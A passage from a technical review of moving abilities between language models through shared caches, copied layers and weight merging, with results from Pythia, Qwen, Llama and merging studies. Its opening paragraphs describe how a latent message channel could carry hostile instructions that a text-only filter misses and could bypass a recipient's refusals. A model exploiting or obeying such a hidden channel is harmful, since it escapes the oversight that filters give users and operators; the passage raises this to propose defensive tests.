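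A convincing test would place known content in the donor's context, such as an instruction to give a wrong answer, and measure how often the decoder reports it. Some of that content should be of a kind the decoder wasn't trained on. Another test could check whether a recipient that refuses a harmful request in text also refuses it when it arrives through the cache. The experiments described here measured accuracy and speed on questions with known answers, so they don't resolve either question.

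Swapping in a message from a different question partly tests what the channel carries, without a decoder. If the recipient's behaviour changes, the message's content has an effect that needs to be understood; otherwise, the channel carries little that matters. When Wu and colleagues split the evidence between two models, the recipient was 11 points less accurate on average with a message from the wrong question than with no message. A recipient that depends on such a channel can be misled through it, and a filter that inspects only text would not detect the misleading message.

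## Copying layers and weights from one model into another

Copying weights requires the donor model only during the copy, whereas a connector or a translated cache requires keeping two models in memory. The result is a single network that has the recipient's size and speed and runs without further training. However, no stitching layer translates between the two models, so the copied part has to work in the recipient unchanged.

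The operation has four steps:

1. List the modules of both models, such as the attention and feed-forward weights of each layer.
2. Pair the modules that have the same role and the same shape.
3. Choose which pairs to use.
4. Overwrite the recipient's weights in those pairs with the donor's and leave the rest alone.

### What has to match

*Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) defines two modules as compatible if they have the same name and their weight tables have the same dimensions. If the dimensions differ, the program stops with an error, but other mismatches are harder to catch because the network still runs.

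One of these is a different order of hidden units, as in the two toy networks described earlier. Researchers therefore usually copy weights between models with a common ancestor, whose units are probably still in the same order.

Normalization can also differ between models. Many transformers rescale the residual stream, then multiply each entry by a learned number. Suppose the rescaled stream is (1, 2), the donor's learned numbers are (2, 1) and its next weights are (1, 1). The donor computes 2 + 2 = 4. If the recipient's learned numbers are (1, 2), copying only the weights gives 1 + 4 = 5. Yoon and colleagues don't transplant normalization layers, which is probably harmless between closely related models because fine-tuning usually changes these numbers little. Some models also normalize after a block instead of before it, and the rule about names and shapes wouldn't necessarily reveal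 that.

Even when two models are closely related, a copied part may depend on another part of the donor that wasn't copied. Suppose the residual stream in both models starts as (x, 0) and each model outputs the first entry. The recipient's two layers add nothing, so it outputs x. The donor's first layer writes 2x into the second entry, and its second layer adds the second entry to the first, so the donor outputs 3x. Copying either layer alone leaves the recipient's output at x, because the first writes a value that nothing uses and the second adds zero. Copying both gives 3x. Someone who tested one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

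### Copying an output, or the weights that produce it

Researchers often copy parts between models to find out what the parts do. They can copy a component's output on one prompt or the weights that produce it, depending on the question they want to answer.

Copying a component's weights from donor to recipient tests whether the recipient can use what the donor's component has learned, while pasting in the component's output tests whether that particular output would help. Suppose the component multiplies its input by a weight, which is 3 in the donor and 1 in the recipient. On one prompt, the input is 2 in the donor and 1 in the recipient. Pasting in the donor's output gives the recipient 6, but copying the weight gives 3 because the component now works on the recipient's own input. If the recipient's input on another prompt is 4, the copied weight gives 12, while the pasted value is still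 6.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) copied both layers and weights from the final version of a Pythia model into an early version of the same model. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, but early in training the models prefer the repeated name, John. At its worst point, the model with 160 million weights picks the right name only 32% of the time. By the end of training, an attention head has learned to lower the logit of the repeated name.

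Dahiya and Blondin copied that head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The table gives the average logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, so a negative number means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

| Model | Early | Early, with the copied head | Fully trained | Accuracy with the copied head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 69% |
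| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 81% |

Copying in one mature head closes between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. The 160M model had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, so its residual stream must already have contained much of what the head uses.

Pasting in the mature head's output also helped, but the change was smaller than from copying the weights. For the 160M model it was 0.58, compared with 1.60, and for the 410M model it was 0.75, compared with 2.58. Dahiya and Blondin treat these as separate tests and advise against pooling them, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

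The controls make the result fairly convincing. Copying eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M and 410M models below chance, so the mature head must differ in more than the strength of its output. For the 410M model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

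The fully trained models mostly work without the head. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%. So a part can be enough to improve a weaker model without being essential to the model it came from.

### Locating what fine-tuning has stored

Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues used copied weights in 2023 to find where fine-tuning stores a skill. They gave each weight a mark m of 0 or 1 and built a model from

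grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × pretrained weight

"Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models" uses "grafting" in a narrower sense than this report does, to mean copying a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. Copying about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The researchers chose which weights to copy by training a mask on the task, so the experiment shows that a tiny set of weights is enough, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the skill only there.

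Dynamic weight grafting, a method from 2025, also tests when the weights matter. As the model processes a sentence, it uses the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the pretrained weights at others. Pasting activations can erase information that the model gathered earlier in the sentence, which makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves a fact or only passes it on. Swapping weights leaves the residual stream as it is and changes only what the model computes from it.

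The method's developers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights on statements about which actors appeared together in films, many of them invented. They then tested prompts such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. Sometimes one of these places was enough. Using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two places brought accuracy close to zero. So a model can either attach the new fact to the name when it processes the name or retrieve the fact just before answering.

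For the recall step, the researchers also had to separate the facts from the format of the text, so they used a recipient fine-tuned on sentences of the same form that lacked the tested facts. Copying the feed-forward weights and only the output projection from attention worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights. Without the output projection, the chance that the right name was among the model's five most likely answers fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two places mattered, but each had a weaker effect by itself. Facts like these, which take one step to retrieve, may be easier to locate than a skill like mathematical reasoning.

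### Copying a span of layers to transfer reasoning

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, tried to transfer such a skill. (This is not the Lee group that translated caches between models.) They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-trained model, all with the same architecture. The reasoning-trained model was the donor and the instruction-tuned model the recipient.

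Lee and colleagues chose the layers by adapting a method for mapping the brain. They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer, scored the similarity of every pair of points with CKA, and reduced the scores to one main coordinate per point. Comparing these coordinates between the base and reasoning-trained models showed which layers' relation to the rest of the network had changed. They selected the longest run of layers where this change was at least 70% of its maximum. For Llama they raised the threshold to 85%, because 70% would have selected 15 of 32 layers. The final spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers, and they copied everything in them, including the normalization.

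Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, a set of 87 competition problems also used to choose the spans. It rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of AIME, a harder American exam with 30 problems a year, although Llama and the largest Ministral model got slightly worse on AIME 2024. On 413 other problems from the same source as MATH-87, five of the six recipients improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and the largest Ministral model lost a point. The gains therefore extend beyond the problems used for selection, but most are small.

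To test whether the chosen layers are special, Lee and colleagues tried grafts of the same width at different depths, covering 85 positions across the six models. Grafts that didn't overlap the chosen span reduced accuracy on average. The table gives the chosen span's advantage, in percentage points, over the average of all other positions. The last column gives the share of previously solved problems that the recipient still solved after the graft, for the chosen span and for grafts that didn't overlap it.

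| Recipient | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Solved problems kept: chosen span / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 12.5 | 15.2 | 8.5 | 93.9% / 73.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 90.3% / 86.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 93.9% / 86.5% |
| Llama 8B | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80.1% / 56.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 92.0% / 84.9% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 93.8% / 90.2% |

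The chosen span outperforms the average of the other positions in all 18 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in only eight of them. That average is also easy to beat if grafting at some of those positions greatly reduces accuracy. Other methods of choosing the layers provide a better control. Lee and colleagues placed equally wide grafts where the weights had changed most, and where the CKA scores had changed most, and the chosen span had higher average accuracy than both in all 18 comparisons. The size of the weight change was almost unrelated to the change in the coordinates, so the layers that training altered most aren't necessarily the ones worth copying.

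Longer answers might explain some of the gain, because reasoning-trained models write more and the grafted models did too. Lee and colleagues tested this by making five of the original recipient models keep writing whenever they stopped early. In four of the five cases, the grafted version still did better on AIME. But on MATH-87, two Ministral models did better with forced continuation than with the graft, so for those models, copying weights may add little beyond the benefit of longer answers on easier problems.

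How well the selection method works also depends heavily on the problems used. When Lee and colleagues used AIME 2025 problems both to choose spans and to test them, the chosen span beat the average of three random ones in only one of six models. They suggest that the method works best on problems within the models' ability, which seems plausible, but the problem sets also differed in size and content.

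More training doesn't always make a model a better donor. Lee and colleagues copied layers 8 to 14 into the base model from each of several checkpoints saved during OLMo 3 7B's reasoning training. The gain on MATH-87 was 0.4 points with the earliest checkpoint, 14.6 points with the one at 20,000 steps, and 6.9 and 8.0 points with the last two. The layers from the last two checkpoints may have become more closely fitted to the rest of the donor, as in the two-layer example, but the experiment doesn't test this.

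### What a span carries, and what it damages

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on medicine. Copying its layers 13 to 18 into its instruction-tuned parent raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to UltraMedical's own score. Replacing those layers in UltraMedical with the parent's barely changed its score, from 73.0% to 73.8%. As with the attention head in Pythia, copying a part can transfer an ability that the donor keeps without that part, so removing a part from a model is a poor test of whether it would be useful in another.

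They also copied spans of eight layers from a reasoning-trained model into UltraMedical, testing 14 positions. Copying early layers lowered both mathematical and medical accuracy. Copying the last eight sharply reduced medical accuracy and often made the model repeat itself. Copying spans near the middle did much less harm.

Total scores can hide damage from a graft. Copying layers 10 to 17 gave the largest gain in mathematics and left the medical score unchanged, but it changed more than a fifth of the medical results, correcting 134 answers and spoiling another 134. The chosen span, layers 15 to 22, corrected 101 medical answers and spoiled 86, but its gain in mathematics was smaller, with a confidence interval that included zero.

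Some knowledge didn't transfer with the reasoning. In five of the six original sets, the donor scored 8 to 22 points higher than the recipient on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but the grafted model's score was closer to the recipient's.

### Swapping layers between languages

In 2024, Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues copied layers between models to combine their abilities. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on mathematics in English and another on general instructions in a language with little mathematical training data, such as Swahili. They then replaced the first and last layers of the mathematics model with those of the language model, because they thought the outer layers mainly handle the language of the text while the middle layers do more of the reasoning. They reported that the combined model scored about 10% higher on school mathematics in four languages than either parent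 or models combined in other ways.

This result need not conflict with the damage that Lee and colleagues found when they copied final layers. Copying the middle layers of the mathematics model into the language model would produce the same composite, and that is close to what they did. Both experiments keep the outer layers of one model and take reasoning from the middle layers of another.

### Transplanting single modules

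Yoon and colleagues copied individual weight matrices instead of whole layers. They ran both models on mathematics problems, measured the average size of each module's activations, and copied the 8 to 128 modules where the two models differed most. They tried this between Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version.

They report that transplants reached up to twice the recipient's accuracy for Phi and 2.33 times for Gemma. The tests had only 50 problems, so the first of these results is an increase from 3 correct answers to 6, and the second is from 3 to 7. They also report a recovery score, which measures how much of the gap between recipient and donor a transplant closes:

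recovery = 100 × (accuracy after − recipient's accuracy) / (donor's accuracy − recipient's accuracy)

For the best Phi result this is 100 × (12 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 300%. Yoon and colleagues take it as a sign that the copied modules work together with the recipient's own to surpass both models. But the donor solved only one more problem than the recipient, so the entire excess over 100% comes from two further correct answers. The models could also write at most 32 tokens in that test, which is rarely enough to solve a competition problem step by step, so the score may mostly reflect how often a model gives a final answer immediately.

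The choice of settings also favours the method. For each output length, Yoon and colleagues copied from whichever model had scored higher, tried five different module counts, and reported the best result on the same 50 problems. They report no comparison with randomly chosen modules. Their selection score measures the absolute difference in activation size, so it favours modules whose activations are already large. The experiment shows that these models still function after a transplant, but it's weak evidence that the method finds the modules responsible for mathematics.

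### Stacking layers into a deeper model

Copied layers can also extend a network instead of replacing part of it. Hobbyists call the results "frankenmerges". Since every transformer layer adds to the same residual stream, layers of the same width can follow each other in any order and the model will still run. It may perform poorly, however, if a layer receives the residual stream from a different depth than it did in training.

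Upstage's SOLAR model, released in 2023, shows one way to reduce this problem. Upstage made two copies of a 32-layer model, dropped the last 8 layers of the first copy and the first 8 of the second, and joined them into a model with 48 layers and 10.7 billion weights. At the join, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, whereas joining two full copies would have fed layer 32 into layer 1. The joined model still performed worse than the original at first, and it needed further pretraining to recover and then improve.

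In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI automated the search for such arrangements. Their evolutionary algorithm starts from many candidate combinations, keeps those that score best on a chosen task and varies them to make new ones. It can change the mix of weights within each layer, the path that tokens take through the layers of several models, or both. It also scales the activations wherever the path jumps, to help the next layer process input unlike what it was trained on. Akiba and colleagues used it to combine a Japanese model with English mathematics models, and the result solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than the models it was built from. Mixing weights contributed much more than rearranging layers. The search needs no gradient training, but it tests many candidates, so it can overfit the test used to select them.

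In April 2026, Kyle Hessling took a simpler approach, joining all 32 layers of one fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B to all 32 of another to make a stacked model with about 18 billion weights. One parent was trained on reasoning in the style of Claude Opus, the other on the output of GLM-5.1. According to the model's card, *Qwopus GLM 18B Merged GGUF* on Hugging Face, the final layer of the first parent feeds directly into the first layer of the second. This is the large jump that SOLAR's developers avoided.

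The raw stack sometimes produced garbled code with missing brackets. Hessling fixed this by training a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps, which took about 14 hours on one consumer graphics card. The loss fell by 39%, which he takes as confirmation that the join had caused errors. But much of the training data came from the collections used to build the parents, and training on it might have lowered an ordinary model's loss too. Giving the first parent the same extra training would have been a useful comparison.

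All the benchmark results on the card are Hessling's own, from a set of 44 tests:

| Model | Tests passed | Programming tests passed | File size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent, 9 billion weights | 41 | 13 of 15 | 5.3 GB | 126 |
| Stack before repair | 39 | 11 of 15 | not given | not given |
| Stack after repair | 40 | 12 of 15 | 9.2 GB | 66 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35 billion weights | 38 | 12 of 15 | 22 GB | 174 |

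Hessling emphasizes that the stack beat the much larger Qwen model. However, it did slightly worse than its first parent, ran about half as fast, and had a file nearly twice as large. Differences of one or two tests are too small to rank these models, so the results give no reason to think the added layers helped.

Shah (2026) reported in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models* that the model overthought simple requests and could reach its output limit without producing working code. Shah says the stacked reasoning layers trapped the model in loops. The report appears to be second-hand and gives no failure rate. Both parent models had also learned to reason at length, so the looping may have come from them. Running the same simple requests on the parents would test this.

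## Averaging and adding weights

Merging combines models of the same architecture by arithmetic on their weights. Unlike stacking, it produces a model the same size as one parent. Copying a layer is the extreme case, in which the layer's weights come entirely from the donor, but merging can mix the donor's and recipient's weights in any proportion.

As with copied layers, the models usually have a common ancestor. Write θ₀ for the ancestor's weights and θ_A for the weights after fine-tuning on task A. The task vector is the difference between them, with one number for every weight in the model:

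τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

A merge adds task vectors back to the ancestor, each multiplied by a coefficient λ:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ_A τ_A + λ_B τ_B + …

### Four merging rules and one example

The common methods differ in how they set the coefficients and in what they do to the task vectors first.

- Plain averaging gives each of K models a coefficient of 1/K, which is the same as averaging their full weights.
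- Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose the coefficients, usually by testing several. A negative coefficient subtracts a task vector to weaken what the fine-tuning taught.
- TIES, from Prateek Yadav and colleagues in 2023, trims the smallest changes from each task vector. It then adds up the remaining changes at each weight to choose a sign, and averages only the changes with that sign.
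- DARE, from Le Yu and colleagues in the same year, drops each change at random with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. Another rule then combines the thinned task vectors.

Suppose the ancestor has three weights, which fine-tuning changes by (0.6, 0.1, −0.4) in model A and (−0.3, 0.5, −0.1) in model B. The table shows what each rule adds to the ancestor. TIES trims the smallest change in each model. DARE, with p = 0.5, randomly keeps A's first two changes and B's third.

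| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's change | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Model B's change | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Plain averaging | 0.15 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| DARE, then averaging | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Plain averaging keeps part of all six changes but weakens the large ones. At weight 1, where the two models' changes have opposite signs, the average is 0.45 away from each model's value. TIES keeps the largest change at each weight at full strength. It discards B's change to weight 1 and moves that weight 0.6 in the opposite direction, so the result matches A's value and is 0.9 away from B's. It also drops the two smallest changes, even though each had the same sign as the other model's change to that weight. If B's skill depends on weight 1, TIES will damage it more than averaging does.

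DARE followed by averaging gives the same result as plain averaging if the results of many random draws are averaged. A single draw can be far from that average, especially at the high drop rates that developers often use. When p is 0.9, DARE multiplies every surviving change by ten.

Crisostomi's explanation for why adding changes from separate training runs can work is that a task vector approximates a negative gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces a task's loss. After a single step of gradient descent on each task, the sum of the task vectors is exactly the step that joint training on all the tasks would take.

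Adding separately trained changes matches joint training less closely as training continues. For example, if a weight starts at 0 and two tasks each have the loss ½(w − 1)², both tasks work best at w = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on either task moves the weight to 0.1. Adding the two changes gives 0.2, the same as one step of joint training. If the two separate runs continue until each reaches 1, adding their changes gives 2, but joint training stops at 1 because it recalculates the gradient at every step. Multiplying each change by ½ would correct this case, but it would also halve any change that only one task needs.

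### What merging achieves, and how Cohere uses it

Merged models should naturally be compared with a model trained jointly on all the tasks' data, but many studies compare them only with the separate specialists. In 2025, Yifei He and colleagues included joint training in MergeBench, which tests eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models. The merged models did worse than jointly trained ones on the tasks that the specialists had learned. A year earlier, Yadav and colleagues had reported that merging eight large specialists often produced a model that did better than a jointly trained one when both were tested on tasks outside the training data.

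Developers also merge models for practical reasons, such as dividing the work of training among teams. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model for business use, describes merging as a core part of training. Separate teams trained expert models in areas such as code, reasoning, safety and long documents, each with its own data and settings. Cohere merged the experts after supervised fine-tuning, trained a new set of experts from the result with preference data, and merged again. The final model drew on 500 separate evaluation measures, which Cohere thought would have been much less practical with a single central team.

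Cohere used plain weighted averaging and set each expert model's weight in the average by manual trial and error. Task vectors and other more complex methods gave no significant improvement. Raising an expert's weight usually improved the merged model in that expert's area, but losses in other areas were much harder to predict. To find experts that harmed others, the teams repeated the merge, leaving out a different expert each time. Some of these "collisions" came from small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data.

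Cohere found that merging in the expert models with the highest reasoning scores sometimes made the combined model worse, and it concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than each one's peak performance. It started every expert from the same instruction-following model and mixed some data from other areas into each expert's training. Further training after the final merge repaired faults that merging had introduced.

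Averaging or adding weights takes little compute. According to *Command A*, evaluation was the bottleneck, because every candidate merge has to run on all the tests. Reliably predicting a merge's results from the separate models would remove much of that work.

### Some specialists lose their skill under every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight base models on eight language tasks each, then merged the eight specialists from each base. They measured the loss on a task relative to its specialist:

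loss = (merged model's score / specialist's score − 1) × 100%

On average over the eight tasks, four of the methods lost 13% to 34%, and DARE lost 21% to 66%. Larger models did not merge more easily. Plain averaging lost 14% with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, 17% with 7 billion and 19% with 14 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-weight model.

| Task | Specialist | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
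|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| MNLI (the same, three answers) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
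| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

QQP and WNLI fail under every method, and other tasks survive most of them. Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly on the method. Their statistical test found a very strong effect of task and no significant effect of method. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the method has none, and the table contains large differences between methods. For example, QNLI falls 7 points with averaging and 31 with TIES.

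The scores also suggest that "collapse" covers several kinds of failure. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 17% means the merged model usually gives the wrong one, which looks more like reversed answers than missing knowledge. On QQP, all the methods reach exactly 63.2%, probably because the merged models give the same answer to every question. DARE's score of zero on two-answer tasks suggests the model no longer produces a valid answer. A little further training might help with some of these faults, as it did with Cohere's.

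Cao and colleagues found similar results when they merged 25 random groups of eight Mistral-7B adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection. In two thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30%, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist.

### Is mergeability a property of one model or of a pair?

Two studies from January 2026 looked for predictors of successful merges and reached opposite conclusions about what kind of property mergeability is.

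In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) treat mergeability as a property of a single update. They took questions that a language model with 3 billion weights answered wrongly and trained one LoRA adapter per question on a relevant Wikipedia article. For Llama, 639 adapters corrected the answer to their question. They then merged each of these adapters with randomly chosen others, usually 50 at a time, and repeated this with new partners. An adapter's mergeability score is the fraction of merges after which the model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

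The scores varied far more than chance would produce. The best predictor was the gap, before training, between the probability the model gave its preferred answer and the probability it gave the correct one. Corrections survived merging more often when this gap was small. In 81 tasks from Lots-of-LoRAs, adapters also merged better when the base model already did fairly well at the task. For single facts, the size of the weight change had almost no correlation with mergeability, but the adapters that merged worst in Lots-of-LoRAs had clearly larger changes than the rest.

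To test whether partners matter, Rahamim and colleagues merged adapters that had perfect scores with partners from each level of mergeability. The corrections survived about equally well whatever the partner, which the researchers took as evidence that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself. But these adapters had already survived every random merge, so they were the least likely to depend on their partners. The same test on adapters with middling scores would be more informative.

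Rahamim and colleagues also used the finding to set merging coefficients, giving more weight to tasks on which the base model does badly. In a merge of four tasks, the merged model kept more skill on the two weak tasks and lost little on the two strong ones. The method is sensible, but it has not been tested much.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's success in merging depends on its partner and the merging method. They fine-tuned two CLIP image models separately on each of 20 classification tasks, then merged all 190 pairs of specialists from each model, using five methods. Before merging each pair, they calculated 28 measures. Some compare the two specialists' task vectors, others their activations for the same images, and others their gradients. The researchers combined the measures into a score with a linear formula, which they tested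 on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

The correlation between the predicted and actual success of these pairs ranged from 0.45 for task arithmetic on one CLIP model to 0.70 for plain averaging on the other. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, which is between a fifth and a half. The formula was built to rank pairs, so it can help a developer decide which pair to try first, but it doesn't estimate the merged model's accuracy.

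Differences between the specialists' gradients most consistently predicted a poor merge. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on one CLIP model and 0.13 on the other, more than removing any other group. The other useful measures varied by merging method. Plain averaging, DARE and a method based on singular vectors had the same five strongest predictors, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five.

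The contrast between averaging and task arithmetic is surprising because, for two models, the rules differ only in the coefficient, which is ½ in averaging and chosen by the developer in task arithmetic. If changing the strength of a merge is enough to change which indicators predict its success, a single number describing one model can't fully explain why merges succeed.

The two findings are partly compatible. Rahamim and colleagues average over many partners, which hides any effect of a particular partner, while Zhou and colleagues study pairs, where such effects are easiest to see. Rahamim and colleagues' results also changed with the merging algorithm. Data from either study could be used to test which view is closer to the truth, by measuring how much of the variation comes from each adapter and how much from its partners.

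### An interference score calculated before merging

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Lee, Eo and colleagues proposed a warning based only on the weights. (This is neither the Lee group that copied layers nor the one that translated caches.) They call a merge destructive if its average score on six general tests is more than 10 percentage points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeds 100.

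For each weight, interference is the variance of the changes across the models. At weight 1 in the worked example, the average of the squared changes is (0.36 + 0.09)/2 = 0.225. Subtracting the square of the average change, 0.15² = 0.0225, leaves an interference of 0.2025. The other two weights have 0.04 and 0.0225, so the mean interference is about 0.088. The score for a merge of K models is

score = c × √(mean interference / K)

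where c is a multiplier applied to the averaged task vector. The default is c = 1/K, so merging two models adds only half of their average change. With these settings the example scores 0.105. Changes in real models are far smaller, and the warning threshold is 0.0019. Lee and colleagues also shrink the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest before averaging.

There is some theoretical reason to expect variance to matter. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard bound for two models:

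loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (β/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here β limits how sharply the loss can curve. For two models, the squared distance is four times the interference summed over all the weights, so higher interference means a weaker guarantee. Distant models may still merge well if the loss is nearly flat between them.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges of models from four families. Seven were destructive and 15 harmless, with nothing in between. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. With the threshold fixed, they predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them. Twelve predictions were correct, including those for three of the five destructive merges. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct for nine.

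One of the two it missed combined Qwen2.5's Coder model with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their task vectors presumably point in nearly the same direction, which makes the variance small however far both have moved from the base. The merged model would then lie roughly on the line from the base to Coder, and its collapse suggests a loss barrier on that line. No measure of disagreement between the specialists can detect this problem. The merge's score of 0.00019 was also lower than those of two harmless merges, so moving the threshold would not completely separate the collapsed merges from the harmless ones.

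All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models. Four of the five that the score flagged paired the Coder model with another specialist, and Lee and colleagues built the fifth themselves. They screened 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and all scored below half the threshold. The score may therefore reflect little more than how far Qwen's Coder moved from its base, and it needs testing on destructive merges in other model families.

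Lee and colleagues' pair of models is better evidence that the score measures something general. They continued training one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on medical abstracts, calculating the score during training. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Merging the two copies after one billion tokens each did no harm. The researchers then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. Both specialists were now better in their own subjects but, like Cohere's strongest reasoning models, worse for merging. The score passed the threshold, and the merged model fell 20 points below the base, as predicted.

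### What the repair restores

Lee and colleagues' repair is called PRISM, like the unrelated method for carrying safety directions between models. It averages the task vectors, then sets a threshold for each layer equal to √(2 log n) times the square root of the layer's mean interference, where n is the number of weights in the layer. Averaged changes below the threshold become zero, and larger ones shrink by the threshold. In a layer with 50 million weights, √(2 log n) is about 6, so very few changes exceed the threshold. If fewer than 0.1% do, PRISM lowers the threshold to keep about 0.1%.

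The table shows results for merging the Math and Coder versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Update sizes are relative to the plain average, and the coding test is HumanEval.

| Model | Size of update | Average of six tests | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 68.0 | 62.8 |
| Plain average | 100% | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| TIES | 80% | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| DARE, dropping 90% | 285% | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain average, shrunk to PRISM's size | 2.2% | 68.1 | 62.2 |
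| PRISM's threshold, without shrinking the survivors | 12.6% | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| PRISM | 2.2% | 67.8 | 65.9 |

PRISM prevents the collapse, but so does multiplying the plain average by a small number. If the changes PRISM keeps stay at full size, performance drops again. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making the update very small, which returns the model nearly to its base. PRISM still beats the shrunken average on this coding test and three others, by 1.6 to 3.7 points, so the changes it selects seem to add some useful skill. In this merge it kept 0.1% of the changes, which suggests that the minimum share, rather than the measured interference, determined how many it kept.

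The repaired model still doesn't combine its parents' abilities. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the mathematics specialist scores 53.6% and the repaired merge scores 30.2%. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 44%, which they would count as severe. PRISM also leaves the plain average unchanged when little of the interference comes from opposing signs, so it doesn't repair the two destructive merges that the score missed.

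### Conflicting weights or incompatible representations?

Cao and colleagues conclude that merging fails because models represent their tasks in incompatible ways, not because training moved the same weights in different directions, which is the assumption behind TIES and DARE. They merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between task vectors, including how often the signs differ. None of the four had a statistically significant correlation with the loss. The distance between the specialists' last-layer activations on the same inputs had a significant correlation for every merging method except DARE.

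The difference is less clear than it sounds, because Cao and colleagues report p-values for these pairs, not correlations. With 28 pairs, their p-values for activation distance, again leaving out DARE, correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. Those for the best weight measure correspond to about 0.25 to 0.33, which is weaker but not negligible. Cao and colleagues say they can't rule out a relation.

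Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It starts from the fact that if two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, no merged model's activations can be closer than Δ/2 to both. But the theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models has a low training loss, which is untrue when a merge collapses. A distance between activations may also be harmless, because later layers can ignore some differences, as the stitching experiments showed.

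Lee and colleagues predict collapse from weights, but their results are consistent with those of Cao and colleagues. Both groups found that the usual measures of conflict don't predict collapse. All four of Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios or angles, which stay the same if every change becomes ten times larger. Lee and colleagues tested similar ratios, including ones based on opposing signs, and found that harmless merges tended to have more conflict than destructive ones. Their own score works because it also depends on the size of the changes.

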